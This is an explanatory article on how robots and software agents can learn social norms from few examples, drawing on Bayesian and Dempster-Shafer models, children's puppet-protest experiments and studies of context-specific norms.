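# How robots and artificial agents learn social norms from a few examples

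## What it takes to learn a norm from few examples

Norm learning is the study of how robots and software agents can work out the social rules of a group they have just joined. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new staff member's first day in a care home. The common room has unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. The newcomer learns these rules by watching and by noticing who gets told off, and a care robot starting work there has to do the same.

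A home robot's designers could install some rules beforehand, but not all of them, because homes differ and norms change as people join and leave a community. Sarathy (2019) considers hard-coding insufficient for these reasons in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*. The robot must learn the remaining norms on the job, and quickly, because no resident will correct the same mistake hundreds of times.

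A norm is a community's rule about what people may do (a permission), must do (an obligation) or must not do (a prohibition) in a given context. The context can include the place, a person's role or who owns an object. Few-shot learning is learning from a handful of examples, and one-shot learning is learning from just one. Three-year-olds can learn some norms from a single example. A learner with higher sample efficiency needs less evidence to reach the same level of performance.

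### The demands on a norm-competent agent

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or avoid an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm because it meets both conditions. Putting milk in coffee is only a common preference, because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else.

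The demand often leads to sanctions, which are visible reactions to a violation, such as reprimands or penalties. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might follow a norm so well that it never has to punish anyone. Li and colleagues include them. The choice matters in practice because a learner that relies only on sanctions will miss the norms that everyone follows.

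Malle and colleagues use this definition and some preliminary surveys to derive what an agent needs. It must represent each norm as a relation between an action and a context, and record the norm's kind and strength. They propose a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required), with an interval around it for uncertainty. The interval matters most in the middle of the scale, where an estimate of 0.5 could mean that everyone treats the action as optional, or that half the household requires it and half forbids it. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, bases its account of uncertainty on Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for reasoning with incomplete evidence.

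The agent then has to use its representation of norms to choose actions. Obligations create goals, prohibitions stop the agent from pursuing a goal, and permissions leave its current goals unchanged. Checking every possible action against every known prohibition could take more computing power than the agent has, so Malle and colleagues suggest planning mainly from the obligations of the current context and asking a person when a goal is not among those obligations.

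Applying norms correctly depends heavily on recognising the context. In a study that asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. That figure is probably too high, since people listing what comes to mind tend to leave out rules that hold everywhere. Even so, an agent that mistakes one scene for another will apply mostly the wrong norms. It could classify the whole scene first and then activate that scene's norms, or it could let single features, such as someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, each activate their own.

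An agent also needs to organise its norms. The surveys suggested that norms form a network, with widely shared ones at the core and weaker ones at the edge. When every available action breaks some norm, the agent should choose the least serious violation, which generally means breaking the weaker norm.

Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid approach in which designers install a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the agent extends and corrects it through instruction, observation, disapproval and questions. They doubt that observation alone could be enough. The recommendation is sensible, but it makes learning speeds harder to compare, because an agent that starts with more norms has less left to learn.

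### Rules and rewards

A system can store a norm as an explicit rule ("never throw away an object that belongs to someone") or as rewards, numbers attached to situations and actions whose total the agent tries to maximise. Rewards absorb graded feedback easily, but Malle and colleagues point out that an agent with only rewards cannot explain what it has learned or detect that two norms conflict. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) shows a further limit with a simulated caregiving robot, which should give care from the moment a patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and the robot's description of the current situation includes a signal only at the step when it arrives. In each of 500 trials, a standard algorithm that infers rewards from demonstrations chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of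 steps, because a reward computed from the present situation cannot depend on a signal from three steps ago. A single formula in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, can express the norm. A designer could add "the patient currently consents" to the description, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which past events to record practically knows the norm already. Their reply is fair, but their own rule learner also needs ready-made propositions such as "consent given". They expected it to take a long time to find the consent rule and reported no run in which it did.

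### What the evidence reveals and hides

The most straightforward evidence of a norm is what members of the community say when asked. Opinions from several people show how far they agree, but people can be wrong about how many others follow a norm. Direct questions are more precise. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a Pepper humanoid robot asks a human partner yes/no questions about which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible in each new context. Each answer covers only one action in one context, and the robot relies on one partner to represent the whole community.

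People also state rules unprompted, though less often than one might think, and they leave out the conditions. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, give the example of "Don't touch my stuff!", which may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it". A learner can pick up a norm from a single stated rule, but may have to narrow it afterwards. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its purpose.

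A reprimand can convey both a prohibition and the reason for it. Suppose a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues identify three messages in this reprimand: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and Casey's ownership is the reason. "Don't throw this wallet away" conveys only a prohibition on one object, so the robot still has to find out whether the reason is the wallet's owner, its contents, or the fact that it is a wallet.

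Evaluative feedback reduces a person's reaction to a score. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, pair such scores with explicit instructions about which action to take. A low score after the robot crosses the common room shows roughly how wrong its behavior was, but not whether the problem was its route, its speed or that it blocked a resident's view. The robot must also act before anyone can score it, and Malle and colleagues do not want robots learning by trial and error on real people.

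A learner can avoid that problem by watching others get into trouble. An observer can often recognise displeasure before knowing the norm behind it, as when a police officer hands someone a ticket. But Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reading the Room* that many human sanctions are silences, avoidance or exclusion, from which an onlooker cannot tell which rule somebody broke. Some apparent sanctions are just spite. Sanctions are also rarest in well-behaved communities, which are where one would want to train a robot.

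Compliant behaviour is plentiful, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, yet only the queue reflects a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest some clues. Norm-guided behaviour tends to be uniform, it often requires people to give something up (everyone would rather be served at once), and it often benefits others. Prohibitions are even harder to infer, because obeying one usually produces no visible action. If nobody changes the channel during the news, there may be a rule against it, or everyone may like the news.

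A simulation in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) clearly shows this error. Some agents regularly cleaned a river, so the others never had occasion to move about while it was very dirty. The learner concluded that moving about at such times was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The learner also made the opposite mistake, often failing to recognize an obligation that agents struggled to carry out.

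### How a few observations can be enough

Several of the learners weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule. Its odds form compares two hypotheses, here that a certain norm holds and that there is no norm:

odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation if the norm holds ÷ probability of the observation if there is no norm)

The prior is the learner's probability for the norm before it sees any evidence, and it sets the starting odds. The two probabilities in the fraction are likelihoods. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues chose the odds form in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* because norms do not exclude one another and a learner may not have a complete list of them. With odds, the learner can test each candidate norm against "no norm" without considering the other candidates.

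Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who wonders whether people are supposed to return their trays. In an example with invented numbers, the visitor starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the norm exists. 90% of diners return their trays if the norm exists, and 30% do so out of tidiness if it doesn't. When a diner leaves a tray behind, the chance that somebody scolds them is 50% with the norm and 2% without it.

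| The visitor sees | Odds multiply by | Odds for the norm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| A diner returns a tray | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Another diner returns a tray | 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| A third diner leaves a tray | 1/7 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Somebody scolds the third diner | 25 | 8.0 | 89% |

On these numbers, one scolding is almost as much evidence for the norm as three returned trays. Participants in Tan and Ong's online experiment changed their judgements in the same directions. They thought the tray norm was less likely after a diner left a tray, and more likely again after an onlooker asked the diner to return it.

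How quickly an agent learns a norm depends heavily on what it starts with, starting with its hypothesis space, the set of candidate norms it can consider. Suppose exactly one candidate is true and each observation eliminates half of those remaining. Seven observations are then enough to identify it among 68 candidates, the number in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, and twenty are enough among a million. Real observations rarely eliminate that many. In a large space, "return your tray", "return your tray at lunchtime" and "return your tray if staff are watching" all fit what the cafeteria visitor has seen so far, and seeing more lunches with staff watching will never distinguish them. If the designer leaves out the last two, the learner can settle on the first without any evidence against the others.

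The prior also affects how many examples a learner needs. If the visitor starts at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the norm, a single returned tray raises the odds to 12 to 1. If the visitor starts at 1 to 100, it takes five returned trays in a row to pass even odds. Wynn and colleagues argue that language-model agents also need a built-in assumption about the form that compliance with a norm should take.

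Each of these shortcuts can fail. If the true norm lies outside the hypothesis space, the learner may settle on a similar but wrong one. For example, residents might leave the channel alone whenever a certain serial is on. A robot that can only consider places and times of day will learn "no changes between six and seven", and will be right until the schedule changes. A strong prior takes more evidence to overturn. If the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of the tray norm, three diners in a row must leave their trays behind before the odds drop below even. The likelihoods can also be wrong. If the tray rack stands beside the exit, 90% of diners might use it with or without a norm, so a returned tray is no evidence of one. A visitor who still multiplies the odds by 3 each time will go from 4 to 1 against the norm to 20 to 1 in favour after four diners.

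### Precision and recall

Precision and recall distinguish these errors. Precision is the share of inferred items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the learner finds. If a care home has ten norms and a robot infers twelve, eight of them correctly, its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. Either number alone can make a learner look better than it is. For example, a robot that treats every action as forbidden has 100% recall for prohibitions, but it is useless.

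Precision and recall depend on what researchers count. Oldenburg and Tan count norms, so invented prohibitions lower precision and missed ones lower recall. Cranefield and colleagues count plans, because two differently worded norms can rule out the same behaviour. Their precision is the share of the learner's plans that comply with the true norms, and their recall is the share of compliant plans that the learner would use. An agent that believes in too many prohibitions therefore scores low on precision when researchers count norms, but low on recall when they count plans.

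## What children infer from one or a few examples

The evidence that three-year-olds can learn a norm from a single example comes mostly from experiments with a puppet. A child watches an adult do something with unfamiliar objects, gets a turn with them, and then sees the puppet use them differently. Psychologists count protests such as "No! It does not go like this!" because a child who has learned how the objects are supposed to be used may object, while one who has learned only what can be done with them should accept the puppet's way too.

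Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) used this method with two- and three-year-olds, but the adults in their experiments introduced the games with phrases like "This is how daxing goes", which left the children very little to infer.

### One demonstration, shown four ways

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, left out such phrases. They tested 64 children aged 34 to 38 months, nearly all native German speakers, on four tasks each. In one task, an adult put a wooden block on a styrofoam board and pushed it along with a suction head until it fell into a gutter. An experimenter then gave the child the objects, saying only "Now, you can have that". Finally, a puppet named Max, who had slept through the demonstration, put the block on the board and tilted the board until the block slid into the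 gutter.

The adult always performed the same action, but the experimenters varied two things about how he did it, with 16 children in each of the four combinations. Some children saw a demonstration meant for them, in which the adult used their name and made eye contact. Others watched a stranger at a separate table who never looked at them. In both settings, the adult either handled the objects as if he knew them well or acted puzzled ("Huh, what's that?") and seemed to make the action up.

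Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed familiar with the objects, and in 1.13 when he seemed to improvise. Teaching made no measurable difference. After confident demonstrations, 15 of the 16 children whom the adult addressed protested at least once, as did 14 of the 16 who only watched. After improvised ones, the numbers were 9 and 8. The lack of a teaching effect counts against "natural pedagogy", Csibra and Gergely's theory that cues like eye contact lead children to treat what follows as general knowledge. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out that teaching could still make children rely more strongly on what they infer, even if they can infer it without being taught.

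Copying cannot fully explain why children protested more after confident demonstrations. They did copy confident adults more often, and they may object to anyone who plays differently from themselves. But even when they had copied the action in full, they protested in 70% of tasks after a confident demonstration and 42% after an improvised one. The scoring was somewhat lenient, though, because it counted commands like "Take the thing!" and pointing at an object that Max had left out, both of which a child can do without any idea of a rule.

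### Rules where adults see none

Children protested in just over a quarter of tasks even when the demonstrations were improvised. The warm-up may partly explain this. Max had tried to push a ball through a hole with his nose and to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, so the children had good reason to watch him for mistakes. Schmidt and colleagues also suggested that young children might assume by default that adults' actions follow norms, and called such children "promiscuous normativists".

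Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from one spontaneous action, even when nothing in the adult's words or behaviour suggested a norm, and objected when a puppet did something else. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, in *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, described the children as inferring norms "where adults see none".

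A child who infers a norm from one or a few examples seems to have a high prior for norms, which helps the child detect real norms but also leads to more false ones. Preschoolers also have trouble separating what is unusual from what is wrong. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, describe an experiment by Shtulman and Phillips in which preschoolers judged physically unlikely events to be immoral. These mistakes probably do a child little harm, because adults expect them and can correct them, but people would soon switch off a care robot that scolded visitors for breaking rules that don't exist.

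### Where a rule holds, and for whom

Children this young limit some rules to particular contexts. In the 2008 experiments, the puppet made the same move in a game where it was a mistake and in a situation where it wasn't. Both age groups objected more often in the game, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) draw the same conclusion from several such studies. But the experimenters made the contexts fairly easy to tell apart, whereas a robot that enters an unfamiliar room has to work out for itself which differences between rooms matter.

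In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children in middle childhood saw a slideshow about "Neighborhood X", where people behaved either helpfully or antisocially. The children inferred how people there would behave in situations the slides had not shown, and they adjusted their own behaviour to fit that neighbourhood without changing it elsewhere. Their opinions about how people ought to behave stayed just as prosocial as before. They had learned what was usual in the neighbourhood, which is only half of a norm on Malle and colleagues' definition.

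Children also consider who is breaking the rule. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, found that children were more tolerant of outsiders who broke conventional norms, such as the rules of a game, but applied moral norms to everyone. *Children's Third-Party Punishment of Unfairness in Outgroups* calls the wider evidence mixed, because Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken (2014) found that children punished outsiders more harshly than members of their own group for sharing unfairly. The two results may be compatible, since fair sharing is a moral norm and a child could excuse outsiders for not knowing the rules of a game without excusing them for being unfair.

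### Settling a rule's scope from a few examples

Adults seldom tell children everything a rule covers or list its exceptions. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of family conversations in which instruction about moral rules was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!". A child has to work out from a few such moments whom and what the rule covers.

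Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that learners do this with the size principle, which also plays a part in theories of word learning. Suppose a nursery has 16 toys, four of which make music. At nap time there is a rule against either the musical toys or all toys. A newcomer sees three children get told off, each for playing with a musical toy. If every forbidden toy is equally likely to come up, the probability of the three examples under either rule is:

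probability of the examples = (1 ÷ number of cases the rule covers)³

This gives 1/64 for the narrow rule, which covers four toys, and 1/4,096 for the broad rule, which covers 16. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. Nobody has said the other 12 toys are allowed, but if they were forbidden too, it would be quite a coincidence that none had come up. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives a similar example with dice. If someone rolls a die 12 times and never gets more than five, the die is much more likely to have six sides than ten, although both are possible.

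The calculation only works if the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids. If the staff tell children off only when they hear a noise, all three examples will be musical toys under either rule, so they will not favour one rule over the other. Real reprimands are often biased like this because people react to what they notice. A robot that treated them as random would become far too confident that the quiet toys were allowed.

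Nichols and his coauthors apply the size principle to the difference between doing and allowing. A rule against breaking promises usually forbids people to break their own promises, but doesn't oblige them to stop others from breaking theirs. A rule that covers only one's own actions is narrower than one that also requires stopping others, so the size principle favours it when all the examples are of people breaking their own promises. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for adult participants to infer a rule against causing that outcome, but not against allowing it.

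Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn their bias towards such rules rather than being born with it. Most rules people meet are about what one does, so they form an "overhypothesis", a generalisation about what rules are usually like, and use it as a prior for the next rule. If this is right, people can learn a new rule from one example because they have already learned many others. May notes that a complete theory must also explain how people learn broader rules, since many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are things people fail to do.

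Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. They showed participants an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, with the same share of each group wearing ribbons. Participants then watched a video that showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each with the statement "This is against the rule." They judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. If the rule applied to the whole island, it would be a striking coincidence for all four examples to come from a small group, but unsurprising for them to come from a large one.

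| Size of the group that the four violators came from | An ideal learner with no initial preference applies the rule to the other group | Adults who did | Children who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of islanders | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' answers changed in the direction the size principle predicts, but children's hardly changed, mainly because of the younger ones. When the violators came from the small group, five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to the other group 66% of the time, compared with 38% for seven- and eight-year-olds. Children did a little better when they stated the rule in their own words, limiting it to one group in 45% of answers when that group was small and 31% when it was large.

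Everybody generalised more broadly than the ideal learner. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone, but leave its exact nature open. A fixed prior cannot be the whole explanation. If one treats the percentages as probabilities, an ideal learner would need prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the broad rule to match the adults' 28%, but only about 2 to 1 to match their 48%. The adults apparently gave the four violations much less weight than an ideal learner would, which would be reasonable if they suspected the experimenters had chosen the four islanders on purpose.

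How people describe a rule also seems to affect how widely children apply it. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, summarised by Partington and colleagues, children aged 3 to 12 heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. So children often limit a norm to one group when they hear a general statement about that group, while younger children in particular often extend a norm to everyone when they see individuals violate it.

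### What a protest shows

Most of the evidence from three-year-olds depends on interpreting protest as a sign that the child has understood a rule. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives a simpler explanation. The child has just seen one action, so it is surprising when the puppet does something different, and surprises tend to be unpleasant. Adults have often smiled when the child copied them, and the puppet's behaviour makes another smile less likely. By 18 to 36 months, some children have also learned that words like "No!" and "must" get other people to change what they are doing. None of this requires the child to think about rules. Heyes adds that the children see one person do something once, which is weak evidence that a whole community does it or approves of it.

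Familiarity alone cannot explain the results from 2011. The children had seen the same action just as recently in every condition, but protested about twice as often when the adult had seemed confident. Heyes could reply that children have been rewarded more often for copying confident adults, so the experiment does not settle the matter. She proposes tests that could. Experimenters could make the puppet's two actions equally familiar, or reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If protest comes from familiarity and reward, it should shrink in the first case and reverse in the second, but if it comes from an understanding of rules, it should hardly change in either. Brandl and colleagues object on philosophical grounds to inferring an understanding of norms from protest, and think their objection also applies to studies based on interviews.

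Robot designers can use children's behaviour as a standard without settling this argument, but they should be careful about copying the supposed mechanism. If Heyes is right, some of what looks like rapid rule learning is a dislike of novelty, which would be a nuisance in a robot.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of situations, mostly simple games with toys in quiet rooms. Overlapping teams of researchers ran the studies from 2008 to 2016. It is encouraging that these related experiments had similar results, but exact replications by independent laboratories would be stronger evidence. Schmidt and colleagues did not know whether children would draw the same conclusion if another child or someone from a different culture performed the action.

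Paulus and Schmidt summarise work by Roberts, Guo and colleagues, who found that Chinese children, much like American children, disapproved of people who departed from their group's habits, and that younger Chinese children disapproved especially strongly. Paulus and Schmidt also describe a study by Gampe and Daum of bicultural three-year-olds. Some protested when a rule was broken, while others reacted less directly, for example with a question, and their reactions were related to their parents' cultural values. A researcher who counts only protests could therefore miss children who noticed the violation but were more polite about it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) reports that differences between societies in generosity and other prosocial behaviour begin to grow at around seven to ten years of age.

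Finally, three-year-olds have had about a thousand days to learn about norms before the experiment begins. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) points out that approval and disapproval are part of children's experience from infancy. By the time children meet Max, they have seen adults use many objects in standard ways and have often been corrected themselves. This earlier experience is probably much of the reason a single demonstration is enough.

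### Comparing children and machines

No study seems to have given children and machines the same task of learning a new norm from a few examples. The closest comparisons test what a machine has already learned. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested LaMDA, a Google language model, with experiments from developmental psychology. Its answers resembled children's on social and moral questions but were very different on causal reasoning and on understanding other people's minds. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (2024) compares two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2, with elementary school pupils on exam questions about social norms. Both models scored below the average pupil, although GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better than the pupils when combined with a system called SocialAgent. Newer models have long since overtaken both, and a model can pass such an exam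 by reproducing norms from its training data.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models could learn unfamiliar norms, but compared the models only with published findings about children. Children often copy pointless steps in a demonstration because they take them to be norms, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside. The language models kept copying irrelevant habits even when this used up their limited space for an answer. This suggests a real difference, but the tasks differed too much to tell how large it is.

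Researchers could easily give the island experiment to a machine. They would have to rename the Hibbles and Glerks, since a language model may well have read about them, and perhaps also change the form of the rule. According to May, if machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would be some evidence against Nichols's account.

### What to check in an artificial learner

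The experiments suggest five abilities to look for in a robot or software agent.

| Ability | What to check | What children do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How many examples does it need before it follows the norm? | Three-year-olds protest after one demonstration |
| Scope | Does its estimate of what the norm covers depend on which cases it has seen? | Seven- and eight-year-olds take group size into account; younger children do so less reliably |
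| Context | Does it treat the same action differently where the norm doesn't apply? | Two- and three-year-olds do so in games |
| Application to others | Does it recognise when somebody else breaks the norm, and whom the norm exempts? | Three-year-olds correct a puppet; findings about outsiders are mixed |
| Revision | Does it change or drop the norm when the evidence or the community changes? | Largely unknown |

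Revision is the hardest to judge from these experiments. When Max does something different, his action is some evidence that there is no rule, just as a diner who leaves a tray behind is evidence against a tray norm. The children treated it as a mistake, which was sensible because Max had missed the demonstration and bungled the warm-up. But the experiment doesn't show how many competent people would have to do the same before a child gave up the rule.

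Children have ideas about who may change a rule. Paulus and Schmidt describe a study in which Zhao and Kushnir asked four- to seven-year-olds about the rules of a game. If one person had made a rule, the children thought only that person could change it. If the whole group had agreed on it, the younger children thought any member could change it, while the older ones thought no single member could.

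## Learning what is permitted in a library and a boardroom

People whisper in a library and talk freely in a boardroom, so a robot that works in both has to learn two sets of norms and know which one applies. Sarathy and colleagues built a learner for this problem in 2017. It receives answers about what is permitted in each room, one person at a time, and for each action it keeps a pair of numbers showing how far the answers support a permission. Unlike the cafeteria visitor, it has no prior. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which is based on Arthur Dempster's work in 1967 and Glenn Shafer's 1976 book.

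### Belief and plausibility

Suppose a robot is learning whether talking is permitted in a library. In ordinary probability theory, it would divide a total of 1 between "permitted" and "not permitted". Dempster-Shafer theory also divides a total of 1, called mass, but the robot can assign some of it to the set of both answers to represent not knowing which is right. For example, the evidence so far might put 0.5 on "permitted" and 0.2 on "not permitted", leaving 0.3 on the set of both.

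The belief in "permitted" is the mass that supports it outright, here 0.5. Its plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it, here 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Together they form the uncertainty interval [0.5, 0.8]. For any set of answers A:

belief in A = total mass on A and on the sets contained in A

plausibility of A = 1 − belief in "not A"

Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, treat the two numbers as the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the evidence. An interval of [1, 1] means that "permitted" is certainly true, [0, 0] that it is certainly false, and [0, 1] that the robot has no information either way.

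Intervals are useful mainly because they distinguish ignorance from disagreement. A robot that has never seen a library and a robot that has asked a thousand people and found them evenly split could both report a probability of 0.5 that talking there is permitted. With intervals, the first reports [0, 1] and the second something close to [0.5, 0.5]. The first robot should ask someone, but the second would learn little from asking one more person and should perhaps speak quietly instead.

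Putting mass on sets also helps when evidence rules out one answer but doesn't distinguish between the others. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, imagine a child on a first visit to a Texas Roadhouse restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and nobody objects. Throwing shells could be optional or even obligatory, and the child can put mass on the set containing both without deciding how to split it.

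Sarathy and colleagues also justify their choice by noting that the theory needs no prior. It is hard to say how likely a library is to allow snacks before seeing any libraries. This advantage is smaller than it sounds. A Bayesian learner can also tell ignorance from disagreement if it keeps a probability distribution over the share of people who approve, which starts wide and narrows with each answer. That learner needs a starting distribution, but the designer of the 2017 learner must similarly choose how much each answer counts.

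### How the learner stores a norm

The learner stores each norm as a context, a kind, an action and an interval. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the format with invented numbers for a library:

| Context | Kind | Action | Interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Permission | Reading | [0.8, 0.95] | Almost certainly permitted |
| Library | Prohibition | Yelling | [0.9, 1] | Almost certainly forbidden |
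| Library | Obligation | Talking | [0, 0.3] | Probably not required |
| Library | Prohibition | Talking | [0.3, 0.6] | Unclear whether it is forbidden |

Because each kind of norm has its own interval, the format can distinguish an optional action from one that members of a household disagree about. A single scale from prohibited to required cannot. An optional action has low intervals for both obligation and prohibition, while an action the household disagrees about has both intervals near 0.5.

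The norms also stay separate from the evidence for them. A sign, a librarian and a patron who sits reading can all be sources of evidence, and the designer can give the librarian more weight. A robot that enters the boardroom only has to look up the boardroom's norms. *What am I allowed to do here?* later used the same format with a Pepper robot.

### What people allow in eight scenes

Looking up norms by room makes sense only if norms differ between rooms. To test this, the researchers showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and had them type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. The eight scenes included a library, a boardroom, a beach and a public bathroom. Each person saw four and answered the same question about each. A companion paper, *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues,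 2017), adds that people had 60 seconds per picture and that the researchers kept the seven most common actions for each scene and question. The 95% figure mentioned earlier comes from this study and refers to the top actions that people were supposed to do. Of the top actions they were allowed to do, 84% appeared for only one scene.

Then 360 other people judged 14 actions per scene, seven from the list for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. For the library, its own actions included reading and studying, and those from other scenes included eating (from the beach) and washing hands (from the public bathroom). Across all scenes, people accepted 97.2% of a scene's own permitted actions and 66.1% of those from other scenes. In the library they accepted only 43% of the actions from other scenes, compared with 75% on the jogging path.

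The second experiment confirms that such lists exaggerate the differences between contexts. Only 32% of people included using computers when they listed what a library allows, but practically everyone agreed that it is allowed when asked. If two thirds of imported actions are permitted, a robot could do reasonably well in an unfamiliar room by carrying over permissions from other rooms. The 2017 learner cannot do this and starts every room from [0, 1].

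Prohibitions are less specific to particular scenes than prescriptions and permissions are. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) found that, among the ten most frequent answers for the same eight scenes, 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions were unique to one scene, but only 48.8% of prohibitions were. People also came up with fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less. When people judged actions one by one, they confirmed a scene's own permissions faster than those from other scenes (1.10 seconds against 1.32), but they were slightly slower with a scene's own prohibitions than with those from other scenes.

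Malle and colleagues suggest this is because a scene reminds people of what they should do there, whereas they think of a prohibition only when someone considers the forbidden action. Murder is forbidden on a beach, for example, but people don't think of that rule when they arrive. If a robot relied on lists of prohibitions for each room, the lists would be repetitive and still omit some important ones, because the people who supply them don't think of them. Sarathy and colleagues tested their learner only on permissions, which suit a room-by-room format much better.

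### The update rule

The learner starts with all its mass on the set of every possibility, so each norm has the interval [0, 1]. For each new answer it applies two formulas:

new belief = p1 × old belief + p2 × conditional belief

new plausibility = p1 × old plausibility + p2 × conditional plausibility

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1. The first says how much the learner trusts what it already knows, and the second how much it trusts the new answer. The conditional values are the belief and plausibility of the norm in light of that answer alone. They come from Fagin and Halpern's formulas:

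belief in A given B = belief in (A and B) ÷ [belief in (A and B) + plausibility of (B without A)]

plausibility of A given B = plausibility of (A and B) ÷ [plausibility of (A and B) + belief in (B without A)]

Here A is the norm and B is the person's answer. If the person says "yes, talking is permitted", then "B without A" is impossible, so both fractions equal 1 and the conditional interval is [1, 1]. If the person says "no", then "A and B" is impossible, so both fractions equal 0 and the interval is [0, 0]. If the person says nothing about talking, the formulas return [0, 1].

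Fagin and Halpern designed these formulas to replace an older rule of Dempster's that could produce false precision. They show the difference with a well-known puzzle. A jailer will pardon one of three prisoners, chosen at random, and execute the other two. Prisoner A asks for the name of one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully names B. If A is the one pardoned, the jailer could have named either B or C, and nobody knows which he would have preferred. If he would have named C, A is certain to die. If he would have named B, A has a 1/2 chance of being pardoned. The new formulas give the whole range [0, 1/2], while Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if the jailer named B whenever he could. The two rules agree for plain yes and no answers, so the new formulas helped the 2017 learner only where people's answers were missing.

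The following example uses p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2. Two people say that talking is permitted and a third says it isn't.

| Answer | New belief | New plausibility | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 | [0.2, 1] | 0.8 |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 | [0.36, 1] | 0.64 |
| No | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | [0.288, 0.8] | 0.512 |

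The last column shrinks by the same factor every time. Subtracting the first update formula from the second shows why:

new width = p1 × old width + p2 × (conditional plausibility − conditional belief)

The bracket is zero for a clear answer, so each clear answer multiplies the width by p1. After n clear answers the width is p1ⁿ, whether or not they agree. Three yeses would have produced [0.488, 1], which is also 0.512 wide. Disagreement only moves the interval towards the middle.

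The order of the answers also matters, because each new answer reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. If the no had come first, the result would have been [0.36, 0.872] instead of [0.288, 0.8]. Giving earlier answers less weight helps when norms change, but it makes the interval misleading in the long run. After 50 answers with these weights, the width is about 0.00001, which looks like certainty, yet the next answer can still move both ends by almost 0.2.

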